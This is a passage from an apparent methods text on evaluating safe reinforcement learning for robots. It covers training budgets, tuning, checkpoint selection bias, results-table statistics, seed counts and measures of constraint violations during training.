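If the number of training steps isn't fixed in advance, a researcher can stop training when the new method happens to be ahead. Training for too few steps can also make a method look safe. After one million steps, none of OmniSafe's off-policy methods broke the humanoid's speed limit, but the developers suspected that the robot hadn't fully learned to run. They reported results after three million steps instead.

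A training budget can be set in environment steps, gradient updates or computing time. Giving every method the same number of environment steps favours off-policy methods, which learn more from each step. On-policy methods can be at a further disadvantage if a short run keeps the batch size of a long one. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page describes runs of 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per batch, or 500 batches. A run of one million steps would have only 50 batches of that size, so the page gives a separate batch size of 2,048 for short runs.

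Readers can easily miss that OmniSafe's published scores come from 10 million training steps for on-policy methods, but from one or three million for off-policy methods. On the ant, PPO-Lag's return of 3,262 is far higher than SAC-Lag's 1,897, but PPO-Lag had ten times as much data. On Point Goal, SAC-Lag has the higher return, 21.5 to 13.0, with less than a third of the data.

Equal gradient updates usually favour on-policy methods. The reason is easiest to see from the *replay ratio*, the average number of times that training uses each step:

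$$\text{replay ratio}=\frac{\text{updates}\times\text{batch size}}{\text{new environment steps}}$$

In CRAX, SAC takes one step in each of 2,048 parallel environments and then makes 32 updates, each with 1,024 stored steps:

$$\frac{32\times 1{,}024}{2{,}048}=16$$

CRAX's PPO goes over each batch six times before discarding it, so its ratio is 6. If both methods made the same number of updates with equal batch sizes, PPO would get 16/6, or about 2.7 times, as many environment steps as SAC. (Some researchers use "replay ratio" for the number of updates per new step, which would be 32/2,048, or 1/64, in this case.)

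If every method gets the same computing time, the result depends on how fast the simulator is. CRAX's simulator is so fast that learning takes up much of the time, which favours PPO. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, PPO took 13 minutes to run 500 million steps and SAC took 41, so in 13 minutes SAC would have completed only about a third of them.

On a physical robot, running the steps takes most of the time. At 20 steps per second, a million steps take 14 hours and 500 million take about 290 days. The natural budget is therefore the same number of steps for every method, and a method that needs hundreds of millions of steps is impractical however quickly it computes. Plotting return and constraint cost against both steps and hours lets readers apply the budget that fits their situation.

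### Why the ranking can change by 500 million steps

Off-policy methods usually do better than on-policy ones when every method gets one to three million steps. Keswani and colleagues found that SL-SAC reached high returns in fewer steps than CPO and PPO-Lag. On Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, the on-policy baselines stayed within the cost limit but earned much lower returns than the off-policy methods. Liu and colleagues' equal-step comparison with CPO and CUP also suggests an off-policy advantage. Kuznetsov had earlier reported in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy* that off-policy methods were safer than on-policy ones at the same level of performance.

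Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC, SAC-Lag, PPO and PPO-Lag for much longer, running 500 million steps on the easiest level of four tasks: Point Goal, Ant Velocity, Humanoid Height and Reacher Reach. Neither the SAC methods nor the PPO methods were ahead overall.

SAC-Lag stayed within the cost limit of 25 on all four tasks. It earned far more reward than PPO-Lag on Humanoid Height (4,988 versus 2,719) and slightly more on Reacher Reach. PPO-Lag earned more on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. On those two tasks SAC-Lag's costs were 5.4 and 0.4, so it used little of the allowed cost, while PPO-Lag used most of it. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit on every task.

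SAC-Lag's large advantage on Humanoid Height is weak evidence for off-policy learning in general. Unconstrained PPO earned 5,230 on that task in the main CRAX experiments without exceeding the cost limit, so PPO was able to learn a policy with a high return and an acceptable cost. PPO-Lag's low score there is probably due to a problem with its training.

The short and long comparisons can both be right. A method that reuses data has a large advantage after a million steps, when data is scarce, but reuse may add little after 500 million steps because PPO has had so much fresh data by then.

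SAC also reused its data less in CRAX than off-policy methods do in many shorter runs. On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues made one update with 256 stored steps after every new step, for a replay ratio of 256. Matching that ratio in CRAX would have taken 125 million updates instead of 7.8 million. CRAX's replay buffer held only the latest million steps, or 0.2% of the full run.

A higher replay ratio wouldn't necessarily have helped SAC-Lag. CAL, for example, became too cautious at 20 updates per step when costs were 0 or 1. In contrast, its inventors had used the robot's speed as the cost, which gives information at every step. Measuring how much the ranking depends on data reuse would require running the CRAX tasks at several replay ratios and comparing the methods at both three million and 500 million steps.

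### Tuning every method equally

Tomilin and colleagues' tuning experiments show how much one setting can matter. They varied one setting at a time on three tasks, training for 300 million steps with three seeds. PPO's *clip*, ε, which limits how much the policy changes between batches, had the most striking effect. PPO's objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 1 + ε times as likely as it was when the batch was collected, or a bad action becomes 1 − ε times as likely.

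The results for Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal, include P3O, a PPO-based method that raises its cost penalty after violations:

| Method | Return, ε = 0.3 | Return, ε = 0.2 | Return, ε = 0.1 | Cost, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which has no clip, earned 50.3 with its standard settings. It therefore leads at ε = 0.3 and comes last at ε = 0.1. (Two of the three costs at ε = 0.1 are slightly above 25, so a strict reading of the limit leaves only PPO-Lag ahead of it.)

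The clip value of 0.3 came from default settings that the developers of Brax, another simulator, had tuned for unconstrained walking and running, and it is unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues also used it in their main comparison, where FOCOPS has the best safe result on Point Push at every level. Much of FOCOPS's lead at Level 1 comes from the poor clip setting in the other methods, but a reader of the comparison could easily conclude that it handles constraints better on this task.

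FOCOPS should also be tuned. When Tomilin and colleagues weakened the term that keeps its new policy close to the old one, its return rose to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps. That is still below 81, but much closer to the tuned methods than untuned FOCOPS was.

The settings had much less effect on cost. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly every configuration the team tried. Poor tuning of these baselines is therefore more likely to lower return than raise cost, and a new method can seem to balance reward and safety better only because it has better general settings. None of these experiments included SAC-Lag, so tuning might also change the result of the off-policy trial.

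Tuning is fair when each method gets the same number of configurations, seeds and training steps. Liu and colleagues ran most of their baselines with OmniSafe's default settings, but tried four values for the number of candidate actions in SGPC and chose 16 for speed tasks and 64 for navigation. On Hopper, a speed task, the average cost of the SAC version of SGPC was 4.0 with 16 candidates and 41.9 with 64. On Point Goal, a navigation task, its return was 25.6 with 64 candidates but 19.8 with 16, slightly below SAC-Lag's 20.6.

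Those differences may not come from the setting. On Hopper, the average costs with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates were 4.0, 41.9, 18.9 and 1.0. One or two bad runs out of five could easily produce this rise and fall, which has no other obvious explanation. The published score for the chosen value comes from the same runs as the tuning table, so it includes any good luck in those runs. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds would remove that bias.

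### Picking a checkpoint without using the test

Training programs regularly save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*. Constraint cost can swing around the limit, so two checkpoints from the same run may behave very differently. Researchers may be tempted to test them all and report the best.

OmniSafe's documentation includes an example script that loads every saved checkpoint, makes a video and tests the policy for one episode. This is a good way to look at a robot's behaviour and a terrible way to choose a safe policy. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each of which is safe in only 10% of episodes. The probability that at least one of them gets through its single test episode without any cost is

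$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

so the researcher will probably find a "safe" policy where none exists.

More test episodes reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. If all 20 checkpoints have a true safety probability of 90% and each gets 50 episodes, the best one has a 91% chance of scoring 96% or higher. Return has the same problem. If the checkpoints are equally good and the standard error of each average return is 50, the highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 93 too high.

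The common-sense rule of choosing the checkpoint with the highest return among those with costs below the limit can bias both the return and the cost. A fast policy whose true average cost is 27, above the limit, passes whenever its test happens to give 24, below the limit, and its high return then makes it likely to be chosen.

The solution is to choose the checkpoint using one set of episodes, discard those scores, and test the chosen policy on new episodes with different random starts. Every method should get the same number of checkpoints and selection episodes. A simpler option is to decide before training to evaluate the final policy, as Tomilin and colleagues did. This avoids selection bias, but a run may end at a high or low point in the cost cycle.

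### Random or deterministic actions

A SAC or PPO policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the program draws an action from it at random during training. At test time, the researcher can keep drawing at random or always use the centre of the distribution. A TD3 policy outputs a single action, so it acts deterministically at test time unless someone adds noise.

Evaluating a policy with random instead of deterministic actions can change the measured cost a lot when the best policy operates close to a limit. Suppose HalfCheetah runs at a steady 3.15 metres per second with deterministic actions, just below its limit of 3.2096. It has a cost of 0 and a safety probability of 100%. If random actions make its speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 metres per second, it will exceed the limit on about 2.3% of steps. Its average cost will then be about 23, which still meets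 a limit of 25, but almost every episode will contain a violation.

Deterministic actions can also be more dangerous than sampled ones. In the earlier toy problem, the best policy under a limit on expected damage moves left, doing damage, with probability 5/6. If a tester always takes the policy's most likely action, the agent moves left forever and the damage grows without bound.

Researchers don't always make clear which kind of test they ran. Tomilin and colleagues write in their main text that their scores come from 128 evaluation episodes, but in their appendix they write that the scores come from training episodes, in which PPO draws its actions at random. Li and colleagues treat the training and test costs of on-policy methods as identical, which is true only if the test also uses random actions.

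The researcher should test every method with the kind of action the robot will use in practice, random or deterministic. If the actions are deterministic, the researcher also has to check again that each policy meets the cost limit, because a multiplier that learned from random actions has adjusted the cost of a different policy.

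## Reading tables of reward and cost

A results table usually gives each method's average return and average cost on each task, each followed by a "±" value. Liu and colleagues' table for SGPC, their method of pulling the actor towards safer actions during training, is good for practice. Its main result holds up well, but some of its numbers are easy to misread.

### The SGPC results

Liu and colleagues compared two versions of SGPC with five off-policy baselines on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Each average covers five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. Each cell below gives the return, then the cost. The last column shows the baseline with the highest return among those whose average cost was below 25.

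| Task | SAC-SGPC | TD3-SGPC | SAC-Lag | Best baseline within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 | 1,331 / 22.1 | TD3-Lag: 2,540 / 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 2,658 / 0.0 | 1,998 / 15.6 | 3,322 / 195.3 | SAC-PID: 2,521 / 3.0 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1,121 / 4.0 | 827 / 0.7 | 932 / 17.1 | CVPO: 1,244 / 10.8 |
| Walker Velocity | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,851 / 11.7 | 921 / 27.1 | TD3-Lag: 2,680 / 14.1 |
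| Humanoid Velocity | 6,006 / 0.0 | 5,926 / 0.8 | 5,974 / 0.5 | SAC-Lag: 5,974 / 0.5 |
| Point Goal | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.3 / 9.6 | 20.6 / 21.3 | CVPO: 26.8 / 24.9 |
| Car Goal | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.5 / 14.4 | 34.8 / 25.9 | SAC-PID: 34.8 / 23.1 |
| Point Button | 29.4 / 14.4 | 33.8 / 8.8 | 32.6 / 26.9 | TD3-PID: 35.2 / 20.5 |

Both versions of SGPC kept their average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. The baselines exceeded it in 13 of 40 cases, though by less than 3 in eight of them. On every task, one of the SGPC versions had the lowest cost of all seven methods.

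The returns are more mixed. An SGPC version had the highest return within the limit on four tasks, all with speed limits. On Hopper and the three navigation tasks, a baseline earned more. (Picking the best of five baselines flatters them a little, just as picking the best checkpoint does.)

When the limit is 25, a method with a cost of 13 satisfies it no better than one with a cost of 24. Someone who wants a lower cost can train any of these methods with a lower limit, as Liu and colleagues did on four of the tasks. On Point Goal, CVPO trained with a limit of 5 had a return of 25.8 and a cost of 7.3. It exceeded its limit, but still had a higher return and a lower cost than SAC-SGPC trained with a limit of 25.

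The tests with tighter limits are also the best evidence for SGPC. It met limits of 15 and 5 in all 16 cases. On the same four tasks, the baselines exceeded the limit in 6 of 20 cases when it was 25, in 11 when it was 15 and in 13 when it was 5.

Some of the baselines' results vary too erratically for the cost limit alone to explain them. TD3-Lag's cost on Hopper was 73 with a limit of 25, 7 with a limit of 15 and 390 with a limit of 5. SAC-Lag's return on Ant was 1,331, 964 and 1,953 at the same three limits, although a tighter limit can't raise the best achievable return. Differences of this size probably come from a few bad training runs.

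In the equal-step comparison with on-policy methods, CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks and CUP exceeded it on two. Neither earned more than 17.2 on any of the three navigation tasks, while both SGPC versions earned at least 23.3 on all of them. On Hopper, however, CUP had the highest return of all nine methods, 1,386, with a cost of 10.9.

### Working backwards from one cell

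SAC-Lag's entry for HalfCheetah is a return of 3,321.7 ± 3,430.0 and a cost of 195.3 ± 389.3. Liu and colleagues print the two highest returns for each task in bold regardless of cost, so this return is bold even though the cost is nearly eight times the limit.

Four policies that never speed and one that speeds on about 976 steps per episode would give almost exactly this mean and spread of cost. The same split would also explain the return. If four of the five policies score a and the fifth scores b, then

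$$\text{mean}=a+\frac{b-a}{5},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac45}\;(b-a)=0.4\,(b-a)$$

For the published return, these formulas give a = 1,607 and b = 10,182. Two equations with two unknowns always have a solution, so finding one isn't evidence that the values are right, but they are plausible. A HalfCheetah can earn 1,607 without exceeding its speed limit, and 10,182 is close to the 11,489 that unconstrained SAC earned in OmniSafe's tests while exceeding the limit on 98% of steps.

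This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues don't publish results for each seed. A second calculation supports it. If the "±" is the standard deviation over test episodes, the mean and the spread determine the average of C(1,000 − C), where C is an episode's cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(1000-C)]=1000\times195.3-(195.3^2+389.3^2)\approx 5{,}600$$

An episode with a cost between 100 and 900 contributes at least 90,000 to this average, so no more than about 6% of episodes can fall in that range. Nearly every episode therefore had either very few violations or violations on almost every step, and roughly a fifth had violations on almost every step. These bad episodes are much more likely to come from a single policy that always speeds than from all five policies speeding occasionally, because HalfCheetah starts every episode in almost the same posture.

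If so, SAC-Lag's typical return on this task is about 1,607, the lowest of the seven methods. Its average is the highest only because one run exceeded the speed limit.

A large standard deviation in return can mean that one run never learned the task. If four policies earn the same return and the fifth earns nothing, the standard deviation is exactly half the mean. SAC-Lag's return on Point Goal is 20.6 ± 10.3, which fits four policies near 26 and one near 0. SAC-SGPC shows the same pattern on Point Goal, with returns of 19.4 ± 10.0 at a limit of 15 and 18.7 ± 9.7 at a limit of 5. A robot that barely moves may also have hardly any violations, so a failed run can lower a method's average cost and make the method look safer.

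### What "±" can mean

The number after "±" can be any of several quantities. Suppose five policies have average costs of 12, 18, 22, 27 and 31, for an overall mean of 22, and each policy's episode costs have a standard deviation of 20.

| Quantity after the "±" | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over episodes | 21.1 | How much single test episodes differ |
| Standard deviation over seeds | 7.4 | How much trained policies differ |
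| Standard error of the mean | 3.3 | Uncertainty about the method's true mean |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 9.2 | The same uncertainty, at a stated confidence level |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the standard error as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over n seeds. For five seeds, multiplying the standard error by 2.78 gives the half-width of the confidence interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting standard errors, because they act like confidence intervals with a low confidence level. It recommends confidence intervals for readers who care about the mean, and suggests standard deviations or tolerance intervals for those who care about how individual agents behave. A tolerance interval is a range meant to contain a stated share of future agents.

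Liu and colleagues state that they report standard deviations, but not whether these are over seeds or episodes. The deviations must be over episodes, because SAC-Lag's cost on the humanoid, 0.5 ± 4.3, has too large a spread for five seeds. The standard deviation of n non-negative numbers can't exceed √(n − 1) times their mean, a limit reached when all but one of them are zero. For five seeds the limit is twice the mean, but here the standard deviation is more than 8 times the mean.

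The same reasoning can reveal a single bad episode that the mean hides. With a limit of 5, SAC-SGPC's cost on the walker was 0.08 ± 1.55. Over 500 episodes, the total cost was about 40, and a spread of 1.55 is possible only if one episode accounts for about 30 or more of that, which is at least six times the limit. Almost all the other episodes had zero cost.

An average cost just below 25 doesn't show that a method meets a limit of 25. In the example with five policies, the mean cost is 22, but two of the policies exceed the limit and the 95% confidence interval for the method's mean runs from 12.8 to 31.2. To claim that the method keeps its expected cost within the limit, a researcher needs the upper end of the interval to be below 25 too.

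Under a strict cutoff of 25, CVPO succeeds on Point Goal, with an average cost of 24.9, and fails on Point Button, with an average of 25.1. But neither average is distinguishable from 25. With 500 test episodes, the standard errors are about 1.1 and 1.6, even if we consider only the five policies that Liu and colleagues tested and ignore the variation between training runs.

Such a table can easily include the number of policies that exceeded the limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports this number for versions of PPO-Lag that also learn from an image model's judgement of the scene. On a racing task with a limit of 25, two versions had almost the same average cost, 40.2 and 40.7, but two of three policies exceeded the limit in one version and all three did in the other. A third version averaged 30.5, with only one policy over the limit. These costs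 are from the end of training, and three runs are too few to rank the versions, but the counts show whether a high average comes from one policy or from all of them.

### How many seeds are enough

Tomilin and colleagues trained every on-policy baseline in CRAX with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level, then measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They considered the gains beyond five seeds small and used ten in their main comparison. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

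A half-width of 22% is large for a safety claim. At that precision, a method's average cost must be about 20 or lower for the upper end of its interval to fall below the limit of 25. Lagrangian methods usually target the limit itself, so five seeds will often be too few to show whether they comply.

Using only a few seeds can also give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues found that the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. This can happen when training occasionally fails. If one run in five fails, as SAC-Lag's apparently did on HalfCheetah, the probability that three runs include no failure is 0.8³, or 51%, compared with 33% for five runs and 11% for ten. About half of all three-seed studies would then include only good runs and report a misleadingly small spread.

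Tomilin and colleagues measured the width of the intervals, not how often they contain the true value. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, checked how often bootstrap intervals do so. These intervals estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. The paper found that 95% intervals based on few seeds missed the true value too often, and it recommends at least 100 seeds for each method and task. Resampling can't produce a kind of failure that none of the original runs had. Few laboratories can run 100 seeds on a slow simulator, so it is more realistic to treat intervals from five or ten seeds as rough and publish the result of every seed.

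Some experiments measure how often training succeeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds and calculated a 95% interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed. Even when all 50 succeeded, the interval ran from 92.9% to 100%. The same formula gives 38% to 96% for four successes out of five.

Comparing two methods also takes more seeds than many papers use. Tetteh and Fleming point out that with three seeds per method, a standard permutation test can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With five seeds per method there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.004.

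They also trained the same configuration in two separate sets of runs on a driving simulator. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the two sets. Their main result on the hardest setting, with ten seeds, was a 12.2-point improvement over PPO-Lag. They consider the direction of that effect detectable but its size imprecise, which seems right.

### Normalised scores and the interquartile mean

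Returns on different tasks have different scales, so researchers normalise them before averaging. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual form:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{low reference}}{\text{high reference}-\text{low reference}}$$

Normalised scores for Atari games use a random player as the low reference and an average human as the high reference. In safe reinforcement learning, a common high reference is the return of an unconstrained method, but this works badly if that method didn't learn the task. On CRAX's Point Goal at Level 2, FOCOPS has a normalised score of 244% when the low reference is zero and the high reference is unconstrained PPO's return.

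Point Goal alone changes the ranking of FOCOPS and PPO-Lag. Averaged over the eight Level 2 tasks, FOCOPS scores 63% of PPO's return and PPO-Lag scores 41%. Without Point Goal, the averages are 37% for FOCOPS and 39% for PPO-Lag.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which reduces the influence of such outliers by discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averaging the rest. They apply it to the scores of all runs on all tasks, but it already reduces the influence of outliers when applied to the eight task averages, giving 42% for FOCOPS and 40% for PPO-Lag. In their tests on Atari games, detecting an improvement also took fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

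The IQM is a poor summary of safety because the runs it discards may be the dangerous ones. If SAC-Lag's five HalfCheetah policies had costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 976, the IQM of cost would be 0, and the method would appear safe even though one of the five policies exceeds the speed limit almost constantly.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) shows this effect in real results, because it reports both the IQM over ten seeds and the share of safe episodes over all 10,000 tests. In one task, a small quadrotor flies a vertical loop and must stay below a ceiling. CPO's policies were safe in 83.3% of episodes by the IQM, but in only 70.0% of all episodes. For SAC with a large fixed penalty, the IQM was 100%, although about one episode in a thousand broke the limit.

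The IQM can also make a method look less safe than it is on average. In a lane-keeping task, SAC-Lag was safe in 16.7% of episodes by the IQM and 30.0% overall, because the IQM excluded a few good policies. Yun and colleagues also report that its worst policy was never safe, which is useful to know when choosing a training method for a real machine.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *performance profile*, a graph that discards no data and shows, for every possible score, the share of runs above it. A performance profile for cost would show the share of policies whose cost exceeds 25, 50 or 500.

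### Choosing a winner

The simplest ranking rule is to discard every method whose average cost is above the limit and pick the one with the highest return from the rest. Tomilin and colleagues apply it to 24 combinations of task and difficulty level in CRAX. For each method, they report the number of wins and the share of combinations in which its average cost is below 25. The last column below shows the wins recounted from their published averages with a cutoff of 31.

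| Method | Wins | Within the limit | Wins with a cutoff of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 7 |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% | 0 |
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 1 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 1 |

P3O wins most often, while PPO-Lag meets the cost limit of 25 most often but rarely earns the most reward. P3O may not be much riskier than PPO-Lag, because its seven failures to meet the limit are all averages between 25.2 and 29.0, and PPO-Lag's only failure is 25.3. PPO-Sauté, which gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, has average costs as high as 481. The percentages count any excess as a failure, whether it is 0.2 or more than 450.

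The wins are just as sensitive to the cutoff. At Level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS has the higher return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 is over the cutoff, so PPO-Lag wins with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. With a cutoff of 31, FOCOPS takes that win and CRPO ranks first overall. This recount tests only the scoring rule, since nobody retrained the methods with a limit of 31, but it shows that the order of the top three depends on small amounts of cost above the cutoff.

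Counting wins also ignores their size. One of P3O's eight wins is on the hardest level of Spider Lift, where it earned a reward of 0.1 and no other method that met the limit earned more than 0.0. Unconstrained PPO has as many wins as PPO-Lag because it happened to stay within the limit on two tasks.

A *Pareto comparison* needs no cutoff. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and better on at least one. In the SGPC results for Ant, SAC-SGPC dominates all five baselines, so no weighting of return against cost would favour a baseline. On HalfCheetah, TD3-Lag dominates TD3-SGPC, which was meant to improve on it. TD3-Lag has a return of 2,186 and a cost of 9.9, while TD3-SGPC has a return of 1,998 and a cost of 15.6.

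A Pareto comparison often leaves several methods undominated, and some of them may be unsafe. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag has a cost of 195 but is undominated because no other method has a higher return. The comparison also counts a lower cost as an advantage when both methods already meet the limit. On Car Goal, for example, SAC-SGPC's cost of 13.0 counts in its favour against SAC-PID's 23.1, although both are within the limit and SAC-PID has a higher return.

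Another option is to choose the safest policy that meets a minimum return. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the fixed cost weight with the lowest violation rate among those whose return isn't clearly below the return with no cost weight. This rule suits tasks where a policy can be made somewhat safer with little loss of return. It fails on HalfCheetah, where every policy that obeys the speed limit gets a far lower return than an unconstrained one, so the condition would rule out all the safe policies. There, the researcher has to base the minimum return on what the task needs.

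## Counting violations during training

A table of results for final policies doesn't show what happened during training. Two methods can end with the same return and constraint cost even if one crashed a thousand times while learning. Whether those crashes matter depends on where the training takes place.

### When training violations matter

On a physical robot, a fall during training can do as much damage as a fall in use. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that the obstacle to training on real hardware is the number of falls it takes to reach a good reward. Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym with this case in mind, because they expected training to move out of simulators as tasks began to involve people.

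In a simulator, a crash only requires a reset, and it can help the agent learn. Tomilin and colleagues note that on some navigation tasks an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Someone who trains entirely in simulation and then freezes the policy can reasonably ignore training violations. In a benchmark, they matter mainly because the simulated training stands in for learning on a real machine. That includes fine-tuning a policy already trained in simulation, which Daneshmand and colleagues describe as common practice for legged robots.

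### Totals, rates and overshoot

The simplest measure is the total cost V over all N steps of training. If each unsafe step costs 1, V is the number of violations. Ray and colleagues recommend dividing it by the number of steps to get the *cost rate*:

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i,\qquad \rho_c=\frac{V}{N}$$

Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which a reader can compare with the limit d. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate to the total because the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths.

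CRAX has a measure that counts only the cost above the limit. If Ĉ(t) is the policy's average episodic cost after t steps of training, then

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{dN}\int_0^N \max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

A value of 0.5 means that the average overshoot during training was half the limit. A companion measure, *reward efficiency*, shows how early a method reached a high return:

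$$\text{reward efficiency}=\frac{1}{\hat R^\star N}\int_0^N \hat R(t)\,dt$$

Here R̂(t) is the average return after t steps, and R̂* is the best final return of any constrained method in the comparison. Adding a constrained method with a higher final return therefore lowers the other methods' scores.

Suppose two methods train for a million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. The slow learner's return climbs steadily from 0 to 2,000 over the whole run, and its cost stays at 20. The fast learner's return climbs to 2,000 in the first fifth of the run and stays there, but its cost is 100 for the first half of the run and 20 for the second.

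| Measure | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Final cost | 20 | 20 |
| Total violations | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reward efficiency | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The usual results table would contain only the first two rows, where the methods are identical.

The slow learner had 20,000 violations, but its cumulative violation was 0 because they were all within the allowance. If a single violation could wreck the machine, the total number of violations is the measure to use.

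Averages over training also improve when a run continues for longer. If the fast learner trained for another million steps at a cost of 20, its cost rate would fall from 0.06 to 0.04 and its cumulative violation from 1.5 to 0.75, although its total cost would rise to 80,000. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can hide bad behaviour early in training.

They also acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish a steady cost from a varying one. A method that spent half its training at a cost of 5 and half at 35 would have the same cost rate as the slow learner. Its cumulative violation would be 0.2, so the two measures are most useful together.

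### What CRAX found

Tomilin and colleagues calculated both CRAX measures for four on-policy methods on the easiest level of all eight tasks. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID. No method ever exceeded the limit on two of the tasks, but P3O had the highest cumulative violation on all of the other six except Point Circle. P3O learned quickly but with more violations, which would be a poor trade-off on a real robot.

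PPO-PID, whose multiplier also responds to the current violation and its trend, had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lag on every task where either exceeded the limit. Their final costs barely show this difference.

On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods finished within the cost limit of 25, but three exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned to run, so it had little opportunity to speed. P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, but its average overshoot during training was more than 25. Episodes on this task last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million training steps contain at least 250,000 episodes. If each speeding step costs 1, P3O had more than six million violations beyond those the limit allowed.

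Cumulative violation doesn't show whether an overshoot was brief or permanent. FOCOPS finished Point Circle with a cost of 32.5, and a method that stayed at that level for a whole run would score 0.3, the same as one that spent the first 10% of training at a cost of 100 and then stayed within the limit. A plot of cost against training steps would distinguish the two cases.

### Fewer steps, fewer violations

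The total number of violations is the cost rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a method can reduce it by learning in fewer steps. This is the main safety argument for off-policy methods on real machines. Suppose an on-policy method needs ten million steps to learn a task and an off-policy method needs three million. OmniSafe used these budgets for many of its published scores. If both methods average 25 violations per 1,000-step episode, the on-policy method has 250,000 violations and the off-policy method has 75,000. The off-policy method could average as many as 83 violations per episode and still have fewer in total.

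The on-policy method would have the lower cost rate in that last case, 0.025 against 0.083, even though it did slightly more harm. A better measure for runs that can stop early is what Daneshmand and colleagues call *falls-to-success*, the number of falls before a method's average return reaches a chosen threshold and stays there for a set period. They also report how many seeds never reached the threshold, since a robot that never learns to walk shouldn't get credit for a low count.

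The off-policy method loses its advantage if it explores too dangerously or if every method trains for the same number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag for 500 million steps each and reported only final results, so their experiment doesn't show which would violate constraints less during training.

### Test curves and the actions actually taken

Many papers plot cost during training using periodic tests of the current policy. This curve can miss most of the violations because off-policy methods often collect data with random noise or an exploration rule that the tests leave out. It also omits any spike in cost between two tests.

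The HalfCheetah that runs at a steady 3.15 metres per second in tests stays just below its limit. If noise added during data collection makes its speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, it exceeds the limit on about 28% of steps. Over a million steps, it commits roughly 280,000 violations while the test curve stays at zero.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety over all of the agent's experience rather than in separate tests. The program already stores the cost of every step, so this requires no extra simulation. Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation using "evaluated" cost. Their appendix suggests that this cost comes from training episodes, in which case it already includes the effects of PPO's random actions.

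### Handing control to a recovery controller

SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, reduces falls by intervening during learning. The designer defines a safe region by how far the robot's height and tilt are from upright standing. Inside the region, the policy being trained controls the robot. When the robot leaves it, a separate recovery controller takes over until the robot returns or falls. The region starts small and grows, so the policy has to handle more situations by itself.

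These interventions cause a problem for PPO, which assumes that the current policy chose every action in the batch. SafeExplorer corrects this by updating the policy only on the steps it controlled:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_{t} m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t\Big]$$

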